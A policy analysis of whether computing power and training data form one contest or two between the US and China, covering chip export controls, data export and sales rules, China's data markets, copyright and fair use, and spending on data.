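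So far, production capacity has limited Huawei more than demand has. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, though that could happen if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed flat. China has no access to the most advanced lithography machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Until Chinese industry solves those problems, Huawei can't make many more chips to meet extra demand, so whether the controls on chips backfire depends largely on the controls on equipment and memory.

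American companies also lose sales. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell most of those chips to other buyers. Data centres built for Chinese tenants are at greater risk. The Business Times reported in November that some of their operators in Asia were looking for American customers, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had dropped from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. A 7 percent fall is too small to suggest that the chips will stand idle, though it is too early to know.

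### A few months, or a year?

Rhodium compares a policy that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies with a stricter one. Under the stricter policy, the United States would stop smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraw the licences for H200s. The gap in computing power in 2027 would then be 12 times instead of 6. The breakdown above gives a similar result, since without smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies would have 1.3 million H100 equivalents instead of 3 million, which would make the gap 2.2 times as large.

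The earlier formula for the lag between two laboratories converts Rhodium's ratios into months. The table uses 40-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and 8-fold growth for the case where efficiency improves slowly.

| Policy and year | American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lag with 40-fold growth | Lag with 8-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, 2027 | 7 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Looser, 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 5 | 5 months | 9 months |
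| Looser, 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking | 3 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Strict, 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 17 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Strict, 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking | 5 | 5 months | 9 months |

Doubling the compute gap from 6-fold to 12-fold adds only a little over two months to the lag if progress is fast, and four if it is slow. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 is therefore plausible if progress is slow. If progress is fast, with effective compute growing 40-fold a year, even a 12-month lead would require a 40-fold gap, far more than strict chip controls alone would produce. The United States would also have to keep its methods secret and stop distillation.

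By 2030 the growth of Chinese chipmaking matters as much as the choice between the two policies. With strict controls, the gap is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. Under the other policy, the gap is 3 times if production grows fast.

The controls affect how much AI China can use more than how good that AI is, since half the computing power runs half as many AI workers. That may matter more than a two-month difference in quality to a government worried about how many automated hackers or engineers a rival can put to work.

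People also disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Rhodium traces much of the American debate to whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in chips. Huang and his allies see self-improving AI as one more step in ordinary progress. If they are right, a lead of a few months matters much less and the lost sales matter more.

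### What to expect with one competition or two

If computing power and data are one competition, strict export controls are the most valuable measure the United States has. They would delay China's best models and leave Chinese developers with fewer paying users, and so fewer records of real work to train on. In that case, the government should concentrate on chip rental, smuggling and chipmaking equipment, and accept the lost sales.

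If there are two competitions, the controls still slow the development of the general models that Chinese factories and the Chinese military adapt for their own purposes. But they hardly affect the adaptation, since one H100 can fine-tune a small factory model in a little over a day. The effect is larger in driving, where making the best use of data takes much more computing power. According to the relationship Baniodeh and colleagues found, halving a carmaker's computing power reduces the amount of driving data it can use efficiently by about a quarter.

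Export controls on chips cannot give American companies the recordings they lack. Tesla could train on its Chinese videos only after it had computing power in China, and a policy that treats every advanced chip sent there as a loss makes that kind of access to data harder to get.

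## How do governments try to secure data, and does it fit their chip policy?

Governments try to secure data by limiting what leaves the country and by helping companies at home collect, share and sell it. In both China and the United States, these policies fit badly with chip policy. China makes it hard to send data abroad, although its developers need chips located there. The United States keeps its best chips from Chinese developers but lets American firms build training data for those developers. China has done much more than the United States to create a market for data, though there is little evidence yet that this has improved its AI models.

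### What may leave China

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and its two 2021 laws on data security and personal information let officials decide which data companies may send abroad. "Important" data needs a government security assessment before it can leave the country. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, compares this category to what American officials call controlled unclassified information. Important data includes large-scale data on traffic and deliveries, which can reveal how a city's economy is doing. Rules like these help explain why Tesla couldn't send its Chinese videos to Texas.

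Regulators have since eased the rules for ordinary business. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs an assessment to export personal data on more than a million people in a year, but usually needs no approval for fewer than 100,000 if none of the data is sensitive. Free trade zones can list the data that needs an assessment and let companies export the rest without one. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that assessments have become rarer and faster. But ARI notes that China still requires prior approval for a much wider range of data than the United States does.

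In July 2026, the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Two weeks later, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarized a Financial Times report that officials were considering limits on moving training data abroad. They might also stop foreigners from downloading the parameters of the most advanced Chinese models, but still allow them to use the models online.

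A strict limit on sending training data abroad would have hurt China's own developers. By the rough breakdown in the previous section, Chinese companies rent about a third of their computing power abroad. If their data couldn't leave China, they could use those chips only with public text or with data bought or generated abroad.

The draft that the commerce ministry published on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires approval for many more. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on China's key sensitive data. In the published summaries, this is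 the closest the draft comes to a control on training data. Such a control makes sense because a model can carry abroad what it learned from secret records, even if the records stay in China.

The ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the need for approval depends on whether a restricted technology itself moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but letting the customer use it through a website or app would not. Chinese companies could therefore go on selling access abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out. Companies that publish a model's parameters could get an automatic licence, and anything already public would be exempt.

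Other exemptions reflect China's shortage of chips. In July, officials asked companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The October draft instead offers automatic licences for having chips made abroad. It offers the same for overseas computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves. The second exemption may not help much, because these centres would still need an American licence for advanced chips.

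Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register any transfer of the listed technologies, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

### What American companies may sell

The main American control on data is a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. In February 2024 President Biden had declared it a national security threat for China and other "countries of concern" to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. The rule bans some sales of this data and sets conditions on others. It applies to genomic data on more than 100 people, fingerprints and other biometric data on more than 1,000, and health or financial records on more than 10,000.

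The rule doesn't cover most AI training data. Dagher (2026) points out in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets. So a company that may not sell a Chinese laboratory the genomes of 200 Americans may still build that laboratory a simulated bank where an AI agent practises an analyst's work.

American firms do sell such products. Dagher cites reporting that six leading Chinese laboratories together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, that would buy 250,000 to 2.5 million practice tasks. The annual spending is about 80 times the $6 million that the distilled answers in Anthropic's accusation would cost at most. It is odd that Congress has a bill against distillation while the far larger legal trade has hardly any rules, although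 price doesn't measure usefulness.

Dagher would extend the Justice Department's programme to bar American firms from selling made-to-order training data to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, firms would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data is for. He thinks officials could enforce this because four American companies have more than three-quarters of the market and sell to only a handful of customers. By contrast, an AI company trying to stop distillation has to watch millions of users. Whistleblowers could earn 10 to 30 percent of the penalties.

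His proposal leaves out datasets that anyone can download, partly for legal reasons. Congress has barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials", and limits on publishing would raise free speech problems. The ban would therefore apply to a service in which the vendor keeps fixing and extending the data as the customer discovers what its model can't do.

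A ban of this kind would fit American chip policy. Making good training data takes computing power, and the head of Mercor, a data company, says it spends more on tokens than on employees. Chinese laboratories that lost their American data suppliers would have to use some of their scarce chips to make replacement data.

A ban would probably gain the United States less time than the chip controls do, though. Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, but Chinese data vendors need no comparable machine to make good tasks. They need experts, whom China has, and experience in checking the experts' work, which they can acquire. A ban would also give them the customers they now lack.

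### Which data can a government control?

Data is harder to control than chips because only one copy has to get out and it is hard to recognise. A customs officer can spot a server full of Nvidia chips, but a hard drive full of training data, like those the engineers carried to Malaysia, looks like any other hard drive.

How much control is possible depends mostly on who holds the data and what they want.

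| Kind of data | What helps control | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Almost nothing | Anyone may already have a copy |
| Genomes | Hospitals, laboratories and testing companies hold the large collections | A stolen genome stays useful because it doesn't change |
| Factory and vehicle records | Owners already want to keep them from competitors | Suppliers, employees and foreign branches may have access |
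| Classified recordings | Secrecy laws and closed networks | The same barriers keep out the country's own developers |
| Made-to-order tasks | A few vendors sell to a few customers | Buyers can copy them, and free alternatives exist |

Factory owners already guard their records, so an export law adds little protection. Genomic data is different because a testing company may profit from selling data that its customers would rather keep private.

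A government can also let outsiders use data without giving them a copy. Ukraine does this by having British companies train their drone software inside its own system. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a civilian version, in which outside researchers can train models on restricted federal statistics in secure "clean rooms." This makes data more like a rented chip, since the owner can cut off the user. But the researchers leave with a trained model, and officials have to check that nobody can extract the original records from it.

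### China's market for data

In April 2020 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. China set up a National Data Administration in 2023 to put the idea into practice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that the United States has made no comparable decision.

Chinese policy defines rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to manage products made from it, but avoids the question of who owns the data. This resembles how China treats urban land, which the state owns and leases to users. Under these rights, a company can sell access to its sensor records even if nobody has settled whether they belong to the company, its customers or the maker of the sensors.

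Local governments run data exchanges to bring buyers and sellers together. The largest report more than a billion yuan (about $150 million) in trades, though some of their totals are cumulative. The share of data deals that go through an exchange or are registered with one rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to about 20 percent in 2024. But the whole market exceeds 200 billion yuan a year and the largest exchanges trade only a few billion, so most of the 20 percent must be deals that companies arranged privately and then registered.

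Companies have good reasons to stay away. Listings are often duplicates or of poor quality. The big technology companies consider their own data a competitive advantage and distrust state-run services, especially since the government's crackdown on their industry that began in 2020.

Since January 2024 Chinese companies have also been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. If a company spends 10 million yuan compiling a database, American and international accounting rules generally require it to count the whole amount as an expense immediately. Under the Chinese rules it can record a 10 million yuan asset instead, which makes its finances look healthier and gives it something to borrow against. But the rules initially value data at what it cost to make, so a useless database is recorded at the same value as a useful one that cost the same amount.

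By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded data assets worth 3.8 billion yuan, an average of about $4 million each. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also done so, and over 300 of these were local state-owned firms. Many local governments are heavily in debt, which gives their firms a motive unrelated to AI for recording data assets.

By May 2026 companies had sold 20 billion yuan of securities supposedly backed by data, though most relied on other income for repayment. The first to rely on data alone raised 532 million yuan, with a guarantee from a state-owned company. In June the government stopped approving new data-backed securities because local financing companies were using them to get around debt limits.

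China's National Data Administration has published a list of 100 successes, mostly about services. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes one from Wuhan in which shared traffic data improved drug deliveries and warehouse operations. Local and provincial governments had published more than 478,000 open datasets by 2025, compared with about 364,000 on the American site data.gov. However, 85 percent of the data on Chinese government platforms was incomplete in 2023. None of these examples measures how much an AI model improved.

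The state-funded centres where people teach robots to move look more promising for AI. Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei all have them. These centres produce new records instead of asking companies to give up ones they want to keep. But they compete with developers who collect movement data more cheaply with cameras or simulation.

### More Chinese text

China is also building up datasets for training AI directly. The head of the National Data Administration reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's usable public text amounts to 300 trillion tokens, which would fill only 1.2 petabytes at about four bytes per token. Nearly all of the Chinese total must therefore be images, video, sensor readings and other large files. Their value depends on what they show and who can use them. Officials have set a standard for judging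 that value, which grades a dataset partly on whether it measurably improves a model.

*Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate national campaign in 2026 to build collections of Chinese-language text, along with technical standards and rules for using them. On 5 July the party newspaper Guangming Daily gave the subject a full page. Analysts told Chen that language data was a "more winnable" arena for China than chips.

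This contest is more winnable partly because China has fewer rivals. American developers gain little from another trillion tokens of Chinese, which Chinese developers need to serve their home market well. Good Chinese text should improve a model's knowledge of Chinese law, medicine and history, but it should do much less for programming or mathematics, which a model can learn from text in any language. So the campaign can give China better Chinese models without bringing it much closer to matching the best American models.

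### The American dataset programme

The AI Action Plan called high-quality data a "national strategic asset". According to ARI, the plan directed federal agencies to digitise and standardise their most valuable data and publish it with documentation, so that developers could train on it. It contained little on the data private companies exchange or on sharing data with friendly countries.

In November 2025 President Trump followed it with an order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect federal scientific datasets with its supercomputers and use both to train models for research. This is the clearest American case of a single policy for data and computing power. The government already owns the data and the machines, so it doesn't have to persuade companies to share either.

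Progress elsewhere has been slower. In August 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted that federal agencies, which hold large amounts of farming, geological and health data, still don't have to assess its value. The commission suggested that Congress consider giving agencies six months to do so, and asked whether American companies should record data as an asset. The assessment would cost little and might turn up records that developers don't know about. China's experience gives little reason to adopt the second idea.

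### Would losing fair use lose the race?

American developers say copyright law could decide the competition. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The argument holds only if American developers couldn't get enough text without fair use, Chinese developers face no such limit, and the difference would outweigh the American lead in chips.

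The courts have so far left the first assumption largely untested. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) summarizes the main rulings. In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies had made fair use of books, although one said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't settle the question for generative AI. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

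Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement equals only 3 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power in 2026. The case concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so a developer can avoid the same claim by buying its copies.

Developers are right that they couldn't license the whole web one work at a time. At 100,000 tokens per book, 15 trillion tokens of text is equivalent to 150 million books, which would cost about $450 billion at $3,000 each. Nobody would negotiate that price for an ordinary web page, but even finding the owners of billions of pages is impractical.

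The effect of a ruling on American developers would depend on how much text it took away. Under the scaling law described earlier, they could make up for losing half their text with a little more computing power for training, but if they kept less than an eighth, no amount of computing power would be enough. Nearly everything on the web is under copyright, so a complete loss of fair use could leave them with less than an eighth, unless Congress created a new exception or some form of collective licence. A ruling against pirated copies, or against tools that compete directly with the works they copied, would leave them with far more than that.

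The second assumption is closer to the truth, but Chinese developers are subject to copyright law too. In 2025, ARI counted at least 47 copyright suits over AI training data against American companies and about five against Chinese ones. China's copyright law has no general fair use rule, and its regulations on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property when they train models. In practice, the courts have been mild. In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its image service produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It didn't order anyone to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model. A court in Hangzhou awarded 30,000 yuan in a similar case and suggested that training should be treated more leniently than output.

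ARI adds that the Communist Party could end such suits. American developers therefore face more legal risk, but their models have stayed ahead since the first suits in 2022 and 2023.

If American courts rule against AI developers on copyright, the developers could train their models in other countries. Since 2019, Japanese law has let companies copy works to analyse them, including for AI training, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner. An American company would need enough chips in Japan to train its models there. A strict copyright ruling in the United States might therefore move American computing power abroad, which would work against the aim of building it at home.

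### How much do they spend on data?

Spending on data is tiny compared with spending on computing power. The electricity cost in the table below uses ARI's range for electricity use by American data centres in 2024, 184 to 231 terawatt-hours, and assumes a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned investment by four American technology companies, 2026 | $650 billion |
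| OpenAI's computing power, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Alibaba's planned AI investment, per year | $18 billion |
| Electricity for all American data centres, 2024 | $15 to $18 billion |
| All data sales in China, per year | about $30 billion |
| Practice environments Anthropic discussed buying within a year | over $1 billion |
| Six Chinese laboratories' purchases from American data vendors, per year | over $0.5 billion |

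China's total data sales are large because they include everything from credit records to maps, and most of this data has nothing to do with training AI.

Data can be important even when developers spend little on it, just as a pizzeria needs yeast even though it is a tiny part of the cost of a pizza. Developers also get most of their text free, and several can use the same dataset, so what they pay understates what data contributes.

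The trend in data's share of developers' spending would be more informative than its level. If computing power and data are complements, the input that becomes relatively scarcer takes a growing share of spending. Chips get cheaper per operation every year, but an hour of a doctor's or banker's time doesn't, so data's share should grow. If it stayed at a few percent, that would suggest that models can do more and more of the experts' work in producing data.

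The $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 to subsidise chip factories would pay for 20 million expert-written tasks at the highest price in Barber and Denain's range. Few developers could use that many, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. A government that wants more data has to find good experts, check their work and persuade hospitals and factories to take part.

### Trading one input for the other

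The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and access to American chips, but a small population and little text of its own. The K2 Team in Abu Dhabi made up for this with synthetic text and examples from Chinese models. This worked for a general model because chips can produce the kind of data that was missing. The same approach wouldn't supply car industry records, because the Emirates don't have a car industry to collect them from.

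India, by contrast, has more people than any other country and dozens of widely spoken languages, but few advanced chips. In 2024 the government approved an AI programme of about $1.25 billion over five years, with the largest share going to subsidised computing power. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Developers would have to pay royalties to the work's creators, but creators would have no right to refuse.

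ARI wants the United States to negotiate a data-sharing agreement with India. But the Indian government may have less to trade than the country's population suggests, because American companies can get Indian data directly from users. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan. Ukraine can bargain with its combat footage because one ministry holds it, whereas hundreds of millions of Indians each decide which app to use.

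China and the United States are also looking for partners in data. ARI lists American agreements with the European Union, Britain and several Asian and Pacific countries, while China had a pilot scheme with Singapore and a non-binding agreement with South-East Asian countries. In early 2026 China launched the World Data Organization, based in Beijing, to promote common rules and standards. It soon had over 200 members from 40 countries. Common standards make data easier to combine but don't oblige companies to share it.

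### Policy under each answer

If chips alone decide the competition, data policy should mainly support chip policy. The United States would then have good reason to stop its vendors from building tasks for Chinese laboratories, because each task they sell saves China some computing power. It would have little reason to copy China's data exchanges or accounting rules. China should let its developers send training data wherever they can find chips, and accept the risk that some of it leaks.

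In a separate competition for data, governments need to work more on supplying data to their own developers than on keeping it from rivals. The most important records are in hospitals, factories and vehicles, and their owners already keep them from foreign rivals. Letting a country's own developers use them is harder. Clean rooms are a better tool for this than exchanges, because the owner doesn't have to hand over a copy. Governments could also pay for new recordings where none exist, as China does with its robot centres. On copyright, American developers could afford to pay for the best books and journalism, but they would still need a general right to learn from the open web.

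If computing power and training data are one competition, China's limits on sending data abroad look like a mistake, because they waste some of the chips it rents there. If they are two linked competitions, US policy looks like the bigger mistake, because Washington has spent four years working out which chips Chinese companies may use but still doesn't require its agencies to find out what their own data is worth.
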